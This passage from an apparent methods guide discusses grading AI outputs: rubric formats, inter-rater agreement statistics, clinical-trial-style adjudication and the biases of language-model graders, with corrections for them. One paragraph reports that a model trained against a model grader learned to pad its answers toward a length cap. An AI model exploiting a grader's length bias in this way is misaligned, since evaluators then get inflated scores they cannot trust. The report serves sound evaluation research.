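Small criteria also make automated grading practical. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, whereas a model grader costs about $66. Starace and colleagues compared their grader's verdicts with those of human experts and report an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three language models on HealthBench criteria. They agreed with the majority of human raters on 70, 76 and 80 per cent of verdicts, whereas random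 guessing would have matched half. Both benchmarks' criteria are evidently clear enough for a model to apply much better than chance, but each model tested on HealthBench still disagreed with the majority on at least a fifth of verdicts.

### Are yes-or-no criteria more reliable?

In *Autorubric*, the same two researchers, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), compared types of criteria within a single rubric. They had a language model grade 100 invented chatbot conversations for factual accuracy (yes or no) and for four qualities on ordered scales, including helpfulness and naturalness. The grader matched the reference label 87 per cent of the time on factual accuracy but only 38 to 58 per cent of the time on the scales. Naturalness still had a higher kappa than factual accuracy (0.72 against 0.64), because the grader was usually within one step of the reference label on the scales and weighted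 kappa gives credit for near misses. The rubric had only one binary criterion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against assuming that any type of criterion is reliable in itself.

The legal study offers better support for checklists. Two groups of licensed lawyers used its issue-based rubric to grade 44 answers. For each issue, they recorded whether the answer mentioned it and whether the answer reached the court's conclusion on it. Their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. On this scale, another measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and researchers usually ask for at least 0.67. Half of the total score depends on the final order, which leaves little room for opinion, so the figure probably overstates how well the lawyers agreed about the issues.

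Lee and colleagues then had ten language models grade answers both with the issue rubric and with a single mark from 0 to 10. The models agreed with each other more when they used the issue rubric, even though the instructions for the single mark included the full court judgment. No lawyers used the 0-to-10 scale, so the study doesn't show that people would benefit equally. The issue rubric also listed exactly what graders should look for, which may explain the higher agreement better than the yes-or-no format does.

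Part of the trouble with scales may be the numbers themselves. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took rubrics in which the highest number meant the best quality and reversed the numbering without changing the descriptions, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5. The study converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, by subtracting each from 6) and compared them with the originals. Since a model doesn't always repeat its own scores, the study also ran the original rubric twice to measure that variation.

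Kim and colleagues tested seven model graders on five benchmarks and found that reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than their tolerance of two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases. When Gemma-4-31B graded summaries, it repeated its own scores 98 per cent of the time with the original numbering but only 81 per cent with the reversed one. Its grades therefore depended partly on how the scale was numbered. The study covered only five-point and ten-point scales, so swapping 1 and 0 might change binary grades too. Kim and colleagues suggest grading in both directions and averaging the results, which requires twice as many grades.

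Automated graders can also use a scale too harshly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared model grades with human ratings on seven sets of texts, mostly using ordered levels. On essays by learners of English, three language models matched the human label 14 to 30 per cent of the time, whereas a typical human rater matched the average of the other raters 51 per cent of the time. Of the human labels, 36 per cent were in the top two levels, but none of the three models put more than about 4 per cent of its grades there. On all seven sets, the model graders agreed with each other more than with people.

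Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written rubric left out, such as how many errors a top essay may contain. If so, the fault is in the descriptions of the levels, and shorter scales with equally vague descriptions might do no better. The shortfall also isn't universal, since the same three models matched the labels on answers to long-form questions more often than a human rater did. One specialised grader, Perplexity's Decider, came within half a percentage point of the human raters on the essays. How harsh it looked there depended on rounding, because nearly half of the essay labels were exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider looked almost half a level too harsh if the researchers rounded those labels up, but not harsh at all if they rounded them down.

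PersistBench is sometimes useful as a counterexample because Pulipaka and colleagues chose its five-point scale after measuring agreement between graders. They had three model graders score 30 responses on scales of five to ten points. Exact agreement was 40 per cent on the five-point scale, the highest of the six, and 13 per cent on the ten-point scale. But they didn't test a two-point scale, and chance agreement also falls as a scale gets longer. If anything, the results support using fewer levels. The stronger argument for their scale is that it records severity. Most models that misused a stored fact scored 4 rather than 5, and a failure rate alone wouldn't show that.

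### One rubric or many small questions

Better agreement between graders would be of little use if their grades moved further from the experts'. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, measured exactly this distance. They compared five ways of having a language model grade open-ended work:

- a single rubric in one prompt
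- a rubric that a model had rewritten in more detail
- a list of yes-or-no items, which the model graded separately and the researchers added up
- a tree of weighted sub-criteria, which a model derived from the original rubric
- a prompt that software had tuned automatically on synthetic examples.

The single rubric did best overall. Five models graded school essays and replies to harmful requests, and the tree of sub-criteria had a larger average error than the single rubric in all ten comparisons. GPT-4.1's average error on the replies to harmful requests was 10 per cent of the scale with the single rubric and 24 per cent with the tree. On biology questions, three smaller models did better with the yes-or-no list and two larger ones did slightly worse, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. All five did worse with the list on a task about ordering DNA.

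These results count against the idea that dividing a judgement always improves it, but they aren't a clean test of binary scoring. Experts had given each essay one overall mark, so a model that added up sub-criteria was not doing the same task as the experts, unlike a model that gave one overall mark. For the biology questions, the rubric was already a list of specific items, so the two methods mainly differed in whether the model graded the items together or one at a time. All the graders were also older models that don't reason before answering, and the larger ones handled several criteria at once well.

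The RAND results and the legal study are compatible because one measured how far grades were from experts' marks and the other measured how much graders agreed with each other. A checklist that omits something the experts value can increase agreement between graders while moving their grades further from the experts' marks. An evaluator who adopts a checklist should therefore have experts grade a sample of answers without it, and check whether their grades rank the answers similarly to the checklist grades.

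### Two scores for the same agent

The scoring format can also affect a published result more than the choice of model. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents 108 tasks for agents that operate a computer, such as submitting an expense claim by gathering receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark scores the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Most checkpoints are direct checks of files or records, and model graders account for under 12 per cent of the total score.

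The benchmark produces two scores from the same runs. If sᵢ is the share of credit that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, then:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

In the strongest set-up that *OSWorld 2.0* tested, Claude Opus 4.8 had a binary score of 20.6 per cent and a partial score of 54.8 per cent, so the tasks it didn't complete earned about 43 per cent of their credit on average. *OSWorld 2.0* added partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring treats an agent that achieves nothing the same as one that misses only a final check. It still kept the binary score as its main measure, with good reason, because an expense claim with the wrong amount is a failure even if every other step is correct.

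Suppose another company announces that its own model scored 72.6 per cent with partial credit. That score should be compared with Opus's partial-credit score of 54.8 per cent. Comparing it with Opus's pass-or-fail score of 20.6 per cent would make the new model look three and a half times as good. The partial-credit score also doesn't show how many tasks the new model finished. It could have completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks and earned nothing on the others, or completed none and earned 72.6 per cent of the credit on each.

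Comparing one model's binary score with another's partial score can be very misleading. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a binary score of 21.2 per cent and a partial score of 53.3 per cent for its largest model, Qwen-CUA-Max. Opus 4.8 is almost level with it on both measures, slightly ahead on one and slightly behind on the other. Yet comparing the binary score for Opus with the partial score for Qwen-CUA-Max would show a gap of 33 points.

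A "success" rate can be as unclear as a bare percentage, because the criteria for success vary between benchmarks. *AgentTime* (2026), which runs agents on several benchmarks, counts success on OSWorld 2.0 only when an agent meets every checkpoint, and on a web-research benchmark only when the answer exactly matches the reference. For PaperBench, it has no success rule and reports only the weighted score. Scores with the same formula may also cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives both partial and binary scores for OSWorld 2.0, but on an offline subset of 82 of the 108 tasks.

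## What should happen when human graders disagree?

The insurance company's two graders agreed on 80 of the 100 answers, and whether the model passes depends on the other 20. The company should work out how serious the disagreement is before choosing how to settle those 20.

### Agreement beyond chance

To calculate Cohen's kappa, the company needs to know how often A and B would agree if they kept their overall pass rates of 70 and 60 per cent but handed out grades without reading anything. By chance, they would both pass 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent and both fail 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 per cent, which makes 54 per cent in all. So:

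kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

Chance left 46 points of possible agreement, and the graders achieved 26 of them. One common scale for kappa calls this "moderate".

Kappa can be very low when nearly all answers pass. Suppose the company tries 100 easier questions, and each grader passes 95 of the answers.

| | Original questions | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 55 | 91 |
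| Only one grader passes | 20 | 8 |
| Both graders fail | 25 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Agreement has risen but kappa has fallen sharply, because two graders who each pass 95 per cent of answers at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear when one of the two outcomes accounts for more than 60 per cent of cases.

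Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently (as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate) and gives 0.91 for the easier questions. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied both statistics to clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of clinicians, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, which the usual scale would call "moderate" and "substantial". Switching statistics can therefore move graders up a category without making them any more reliable. The scale was also made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using it for AC1.

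The low kappa also reflects a real problem, because on the easier questions each grader fails five answers and only one answer is failed by both. The 92 per cent agreement is somewhat reassuring for a company that wants to know whether most answers are acceptable, but one that wants to find the bad answers can't rely on either grader. Publishing the counts is safest, since readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

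### Majority votes and tie-breakers

Doctors in clinical trials can also disagree about whether a patient had a heart attack or whether a bowel is inflamed. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) uses formulas and simulated trials to compare ways of settling such cases.

A majority vote works well if graders are usually right and make different mistakes. If each of three doctors wrongly reports an event in 10 per cent of patients who didn't have one, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8 per cent of those patients (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong in 10 per cent.

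The simulated trials had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real treatment effect when every outcome was recorded correctly. When a single doctor assessed the outcomes and was wrong 20 per cent of the time, the chance fell to about 40 per cent. Using three such doctors raised it to 56 per cent if their verdicts were weakly correlated (0.10), but made almost no difference if the correlation was 0.90. Correlations in published trials tend to be above 0.5, so Kahan and colleagues see little benefit in using more than three doctors. Graders who learned the same rubric from the same trainer may well give verdicts that are just as correlated.

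The company can save money by asking a third person, C, to grade only the 20 disputed answers. This gives the same result as having C grade all 100 and taking the majority, because C can't outvote two graders who agree. A and B both passed 55 answers, so the model reaches 65 only if C passes at least 10 of the 20. The total is 70 if C always sides with A and 60 if C always sides with B. If C tossed a coin for each answer, the model would pass 59 per cent of the time.

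The decision therefore rests on one person's view of the answers that are hardest to grade, and rechecking only those answers can itself introduce bias. Rechecking only the failures also saves work, but it is usually a bad choice. Kahan and colleagues point out that this means trusting the first assessor when they pass an answer but not when they fail one.

### Discussion until the graders agree

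A and B could also discuss the disputed answers. This works well when most disputes come from oversights. If A missed a sentence that states the excess, B can point to it and they will quickly agree.

Having graders discuss disagreements until they agree works badly when one person tends to win arguments. If A wins every dispute because of twenty years spent handling claims, the company gets 70 unanimous passes. If B wins by being more stubborn, it gets 60. The graders agree perfectly in both cases, but the result mostly depends on who gave in.

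In Kahan and colleagues' simulations, discussion helped when it made each doctor noticeably more accurate, but three independent votes could be better when it made the doctors only slightly more accurate and their assessments much more alike. A protocol that uses discussion should have graders record their own grades first and keep those grades on file. It also needs a rule, such as a vote, for answers the graders can't agree on.

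### Giving better graders more weight

All of these procedures give each grader's vote equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each grader's accuracy and weights the grades accordingly, even if nobody knows the correct grades. In its simplest form, the method starts by treating the majority grade as correct. It then estimates each grader's sensitivity and specificity against those provisional grades and uses the estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer deserves a pass. It repeats these two steps until the figures stop changing.

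The method can overrule a majority. Suppose one grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent and passes an answer, while two graders with 70 per cent for both fail it. If a pass and a fail were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the answer deserves a pass are 0.9/0.1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.65 to 1. That is a probability of 62 per cent, so the answer passes.

A and B's grades alone aren't enough to estimate the five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of answers that deserve a pass). The four counts add up to 100, so only three are independent. If C also marks all 100 answers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent counts, but the company would lose the saving it made by showing C only the disputes.

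The standard version also assumes that, for a given correct grade, graders make errors independently. If A and B both misread an exclusion clause, their grades will agree, and the method will rate C, who read it correctly, as the inaccurate one. The company could catch this by mixing in a few answers with planted errors.

### Blinding graders to the system and to earlier grades

Many large clinical trials send disputed or difficult endpoints (outcomes that the trial measures, such as a stroke) to an adjudication committee. The systematic review *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual procedure. Doctors at each hospital assess the outcome and send the scans, records or video to a central team of experts, who reassess it without knowing which treatment the patient received. The central verdict usually replaces the local one.

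Blinding the experts matters because background knowledge can change what people see. Kahan and colleagues cite studies of trials for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, in which local doctors and central experts disagreed about up to 30 per cent of internal examinations. The local doctors mostly reported more severe disease, perhaps because they knew how ill their patients felt, whereas the experts saw only the video. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody has an independent record of how inflamed each bowel was.

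An AI evaluator should likewise hide which system wrote each answer. The insurance company can remove model names, shuffle the models' answers together and delete obvious giveaways such as a habitual closing phrase. A grader who uses one of the models every day may still recognize its style, so it's worth asking graders afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer.

C shouldn't see the earlier grades either. If C knows that the veteran claims handler passed an answer, C will find it harder to fail. Even knowing that an answer is disputed might affect how C reads it. The company could mix the 20 disputed answers with 20 on which A and B agreed, and not tell C which are which. C's grades for the 20 agreed answers would also show whether A and B had agreed on the wrong grade.

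An expert panel still has to apply the same rubric. If the rubric doesn't define "clear", three claims specialists may agree on a definition that suits them but not worried customers. Blinding can also remove information that graders need, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

### Do committees change trial results?

Committees are expensive and often make little difference to a trial's conclusions. The POINT trial tested adding clopidogrel (an anti-clotting drug) or a placebo to aspirin in 4,881 patients after a minor stroke or a brief interruption of blood to the brain. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found that independent adjudication didn't substantially change the estimated effect of treatment. *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data alone* reports that a review of 47 trials by Cochrane, a medical evidence organization,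 also found no difference between committees' and local assessors' estimates.

Graders can disagree on many individual cases without changing a study's conclusion. In a stroke trial across nine European countries, local and central assessors gave different disability scores in 25.8 per cent of cases. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* compared the trial's results under both sets of scores, using odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The ratio for paracetamol was 1.19 with local scores and 1.15 with central ones. The ratio for metoclopramide, an anti-sickness drug, changed more, from 0.73 to 0.84. Neither set of scores gave clear evidence that any of the three drugs in the trial worked.

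This is partly because a trial compares two groups. If assessors make errors at the same rates in both, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate). A true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 18 if both error rates are 5 per cent, and to 14 if both are 15 per cent. A true difference of zero stays at zero, so the stroke trial provides little evidence about how much adjudication would help when a treatment does work.

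An evaluator who compares two models gets the same protection if graders treat both models alike, but the insurance company lacks it because it compares one model with a fixed pass mark. Suppose 65 of the model's 100 answers deserve to pass, and a grader wrongly fails 15 per cent of those and wrongly passes 15 per cent of the rest. The expected number of passes is 0.85 × 65 + 0.15 × 35, or about 60, and the model fails. Good adjudication therefore helps this company more than the trial results suggest.

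The trial results also don't justify dropping blinding. The POINT analysis concludes that adjudication may add little when local staff are well trained and don't know who received which treatment. The evidence on whether knowing the treatment biases results is mixed. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 studies of trial methods, found that inadequate double blinding was associated with significantly larger estimated effects in 5 of 15 analyses of yes-or-no outcomes. The association appeared more often when the outcomes were subjective. In cancer trials without blinding, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found a slight difference between local and central estimates of how long patients went without their disease getting worse, but none for the share of patients who responded to treatment. Only about half of the trial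 reports that said both assessments had been done published both sets of results.

### Mistakes and questions with two good answers

Some disputed answers have no single correct grade, although adjudication assumes that they all do. Suppose the criterion is "explains how to claim", and an answer tells the customer to contact the claims team. One grader passes it, but the other fails it because it gives no phone number. Both have read the answer carefully, and the rubric allows either interpretation.

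The company can often tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by showing each grader the other's reason. A grader who overlooked a sentence will usually change the grade, while a grader who reads the criterion differently probably won't. In the second case, a third grader would only add another reading, so it's better to rewrite the criterion to say whether a phone number is necessary and then regrade every answer it applies to.

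*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where even a single grader may consider more than one grade reasonable. It attributes this to missing context and to vague concepts such as "toxic". Most protocols make graders choose one grade anyway. Protocols could instead let graders select every grade they think could reasonably apply, which the paper calls a "response set".

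Forcing graders to choose between pass and fail loses information that no amount of extra grading can recover. Suppose 100 people grade an answer, and 60 pass it while 40 fail it. It might be that 60 think only a pass is reasonable and 40 think only a fail is. Or 20 might think only a pass is reasonable, while the other 80 would accept either and split evenly. The totals are identical, but in the second case nobody thinks the answer has to fail. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people grade, forced choices reveal the underlying opinions only if the instructions cover every such case, for example with a "maybe" option for answers that could go either way.

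Clear instructions also reduce the number of human grades needed. In their simulations of choosing a model grader, one human grade per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three per item on a task without those instructions.

In experiments on 11 grading tasks, the model graders that looked best when compared with forced choices performed up to 31 per cent worse than those that looked best when compared with response sets. These figures should be treated with some care because an existing dataset of forced choices doesn't record which other grades people would have accepted. In one analysis of comments rated for toxicity, Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of people who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best model grader if the share was 20 per cent or less, and Mistral Small was the best if it was 30 or 40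 per cent. Evaluators can avoid guessing by asking human graders which grades they would accept.

### How many graders per answer?

In *Forest vs Tree*, researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a limited grading budget between more items and more graders per item. They used real sets of human grades, including safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, to simulate pairs of models, one deliberately worse than the other. They then checked which combinations of item count and graders per item let a statistical test detect the difference.

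For every dataset, 1,000 grades or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance. The smallest budget that was enough almost always used more than ten graders per item, which would mean fewer than 100 items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a blog post about the study, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five graders per item are often too few.

The best way to divide a grading budget between more items and more graders per item depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Korn and Welty say that extra items generally help more than extra graders if the aim is to see whether a model matches the majority's verdict. More graders help when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. An earlier study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), found that grading a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than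 grading half as many documents twice. It had only three grades per document, so it couldn't test larger numbers of graders.

*Forest vs Tree* also treated grades of different items as independent, although a harsh grader is probably harsh on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) kept track of who gave each grade. On one measure of the spread of opinion about the chatbot conversations, the best number of graders per item rose from 40 to 100. For majority verdicts on toxic comments, the total number of grades needed rose from 500 to 2,500, but one grader per comment was still best. In both cases the worse model had 30 per cent of its responses randomly altered, so smaller differences between models would need more grades.

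*PainterBench* (2026), which tests language models' drawings, chose its number of graders based on how stable the average grade would be. If r is the correlation between two graders, the average over k graders has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so a reliability of 0.75 requires at least 3(1 − r)/r graders. Using a cautious estimate of r from a pilot on 30 drawings, *PainterBench* calculated that it needed 12 graders for creativity and 8 for whether people could recognize the subject, and it used 12 for both. The insurance company's graders have a correlation of about 0.58, so three would be enough by this standard.

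### One label or the spread of grades?

When several people grade an answer, the evaluator can publish a single label or the full distribution of grades. The choice can change the result of a comparison. Suppose ten graders mark 100 answers from each of two models. Every answer from model X gets six passes and four fails. For model Y, all ten graders pass 60 answers and fail the other 40. By majority vote, X scores 100 per cent and Y scores 60. By average share of passes, both score 60. Neither score shows that graders split on every answer from X or that they all rejected 40 of Y's, which a company choosing between the models would want to know.

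There are good reasons to settle on one label anyway. The company has to accept or reject the model, and a rule that turns grades into labels at least makes the basis for its decision clear. Some criteria also have a right answer. If three graders out of ten say that an answer omits the excess when the figure is in the second line, they have made a mistake, and reporting their grades as a minority opinion would be misleading. A small panel is also a poor guide to how divided graders are. If 60 per cent of all possible graders would pass an answer, three graders chosen at random will still be unanimous 28 per cent of the time.

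*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses two scoring methods within one benchmark, depending on how much human graders agree. Where they mostly agree, as on whether an item is political, it takes the majority label as correct. Where they don't, it compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer with the shares of people who chose it. This seems sensible, although low agreement can also come from careless grading, and matching careless grades shouldn't raise a model's score.

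The insurance company could divide its rubric in a similar way. It could use one adjudicated label for whether an answer states the excess, and report the full spread of grades for whether the answer is clear. If clarity has to count towards the pass mark, the company will still need a rule for converting the spread into a pass or a fail. It should also keep each grader's original grades so that anyone who prefers a different rule can recalculate the total.

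## How far can a language model be trusted as the grader?

Paying ten people to grade every answer soon becomes expensive, so many evaluators have a language model do most of the grading and ask people to check a sample. The model makes mistakes, some of which consistently favour one kind of answer. If the sample shows how often the model is wrong, the evaluator can correct the total. But the correction adds uncertainty, and if the model grades poorly, the evaluator may learn more from the human grades alone.

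### What a model grader reads and returns

Suppose the insurance company uses a model grader for its 100 answers. For each answer, a program builds a prompt containing the customer's question, the answer, the rubric and an instruction to reply with a pass or a fail. The prompt may also include a reference answer by a claims handler, so that the grader doesn't need prior information about the policy. The grader's reply often gives some reasoning before the verdict. Another program, the parser, finds the verdict and records it. In pairwise grading, the prompt contains two answers to the same question and the grader picks the better one.

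A change to the prompt or the parser can therefore change a grade while the answer stays the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the opening verdicts and the final ones. But the parser recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read an opening verdict, so some of the gain may have come from unreadable openings. Nobody can work out how much, because the researchers didn't keep the raw replies.

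### Position, length and family

In pairwise grading, the order of the two answers can affect the verdict. Yang and colleagues tested eight graders from two families, Qwen3 and MiniMax, on 419 pairs of answers designed to cause grading errors. They swapped the order of each pair and counted how often the grader changed its choice. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its choice on 32 per cent of the pairs, and the MiniMax models on 12 to 15 per cent. To deal with this, a protocol can run both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice.

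Graders also tend to reward length. Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler and measured a length bias of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Again, the more accurate graders were less biased but still showed some bias.

The preference for length has larger effects when developers use a grader's scores to train a model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for medical answers that a model grader scored highly against a rubric. The share of answers that reached a cap of 4,000 characters rose from 4 per cent before training to 97 per cent with gpt-oss-120b as the grader and 43 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, a penalty for length cut the share to 0.2 per cent without lowering the model's score on HealthBench.

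It is harder to show that a grader unfairly prefers its own answers, or those of models from the same family. A Gemma model may pick Gemma's answers more often because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate favouritism from quality. One way is to compare the grader with others that grade the same answers. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the win rate each grader gave its own family and subtracted the average win rate the other graders gave that family. The difference was +3.8 percentage points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen, meaning that Qwen gave its own family a lower win rate than the other graders did.

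Hiding the author's name, which helps with human graders, seems to do little for models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that models favoured their own answers even after accounting for answer order and how generously each grader scored. Telling the graders which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8 per cent, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it. A model may recognize a familiar style without a name, or it may judge answers by the same standards as related models, in which case even fully concealing who wrote an answer would not remove the preference.

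Some graders are also too strict or too lenient with everyone, like the models that gave almost no learners' essays a top mark. An evaluator can correct for this bias if it is stable and has been measured.

### Correcting the pass rate

A grader passes a share of the good answers (those that deserve a pass) equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the bad ones equal to 1 minus its specificity:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

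Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 40 per cent of the answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected pass rate is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 286 are good, and the grader passes 257 of them. It also passes 143 of the 714 bad ones, for a total of 400.

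Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when two-thirds of the answers are good. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent would score 41, and one with a true rate of 90 would score 83, so the gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 42.

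The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample of answers that both experts and the model have graded. Those estimates are uncertain too. If r is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity, n the number of answers in the test, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of good and bad answers in the validation sample, then approximately:

variance of t = [r(1 − r)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

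The table applies this to a test of 100 answers with a true rate of 29 per cent and a validation sample of 50 good and 50 bad answers.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts grade the test themselves | 1 | 1 | ±9 points |
| Fairly good model | 0.90 | 0.80 | ±18 points |
| Weak model | 0.70 | 0.60 | ±48 points |

The weak model's result is useless mainly because the variance formula divides by 0.3² for that model, compared with 0.7² for the fairly good one. This difference alone makes the weak model's variance more than five times as large. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the grader passes good and bad answers at the same rate and the formula divides by zero.

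If the fairly good model graded thousands more answers, its margin would fall from 18 points to about 12 and stay there, because the validation sample would still contain only 100 answers. The company would do better to have its experts grade the 100 test answers directly.

In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 validation answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that the corrected 95 per cent range contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. The usual range around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. They also applied the method to win rates from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models they examined, but the ranges were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

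### When the correction fails

The formula treats the experts' grades as ground truth, so the company has to settle its experts' disagreements first. It also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the validation sample and in the test.

The share of good answers can differ between the validation answers and the test answers, which is an advantage over a basic form of prediction-powered inference, another common method. That method takes the difference between the grader's total and the experts' total in the validation sample and subtracts it from the grader's test result. If half the validation answers are good, the grader above passes 55 per cent of them, 5 points too many. Subtracting 5 from the observed 40 gives 35 per cent, when the true rate is 29. Subtraction works when the validation answers are a random sample of the test answers, but not when the company deliberately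 includes more bad ones.

Neither method works if the grader's error rates on the test answers differ from those on the validation answers. A grader biased towards long answers will have a lower specificity for a wordy model than for a terse one. If it is biased towards models from its own family, one pair of error rates can't be right for every model in a comparison, so the company needs validation answers from each model. Planting errors is a simple way to get bad answers, but a deleted exclusion may be easier to spot than the subtler mistakes models make unprompted. The measured specificity would then be too high, and so would the corrected pass rate.

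*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the grader's error rates in its estimate and can let those rates differ between kinds of answer. It notes that most evaluations still treat the grader's output as ground truth or rely on informal fixes, such as combining several prompts.

### The AI Security Institute's regression framework

The correction gives a better total but doesn't explain the grader's mistakes. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses regression to estimate both the grader's biases and the tested models' performance from the same grades.

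Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same questions, and a person and a model grader both mark every answer from 1 to 10. The regression gives each grade an underlying score:

score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the model + effect of that grader with that model

If the person's average marks are 7 for A and 6 for B, and the model grader's are 6 and 4, the model grader is stricter by 1.5 points on average. It also puts A two points ahead of B, while the person puts A one point ahead. The grader effect captures the strictness, and the combined effect in the last term captures the extra point in A's favour. If the model grader belongs to A's family, that extra point may be favouritism. An evaluator can add terms, such as answer length, to test for other biases.

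The actual regression puts the underlying score on a continuous scale and estimates the cut-off between each pair of neighbouring marks. It does this instead of averaging the marks because the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. The method is also Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for every effect. If the range for favouritism runs from slightly negative to strongly positive, the evaluator needs more data before concluding that the grader is biased.

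Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated grades. Their analysis finds that the model grader is stricter than the human expert and that one tested model is better than the other. Because they generated the data, the example shows how the analysis works but is not evidence of how strict real graders are. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the method, says evaluators need to check a grader's reliability on the specific task before relying on it.

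*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, applied a similar regression to real verdicts. It found that graders were somewhat less likely to fail a response from their own model family, after allowing for how strict each grader was and how often each tested model gave unacceptable responses. Adjusting for this bias did not change the order of the tested models.

The regression can show how a model grader differs from people only if the data include human grades. Otherwise it shows only how model graders differ from each other, and a fault they all share becomes part of the baseline and can't be detected. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, designed a related method for cases with few human labels. It assumes that people and the model respond to the same underlying quality, and that features such as length or tone shift the model's grades away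 from it. Using six graders and two benchmarks, they estimated these shifts and brought the models' grades closer to people's.

### How much human grading can a model save?

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a grader is no more accurate at grading than the tested model is at its task, even a perfect method of correcting the grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Combining 100 human labels with a million machine grades would therefore give a result no more precise than 200 human labels would.

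The proof starts from the correlation, ρ, between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones. The best unbiased method can make each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and his co-authors then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader agrees with the correct verdicts at least 50 per cent of the time but at a rate no higher than the tested model's own score. Under those conditions, each human label is worth at most two.

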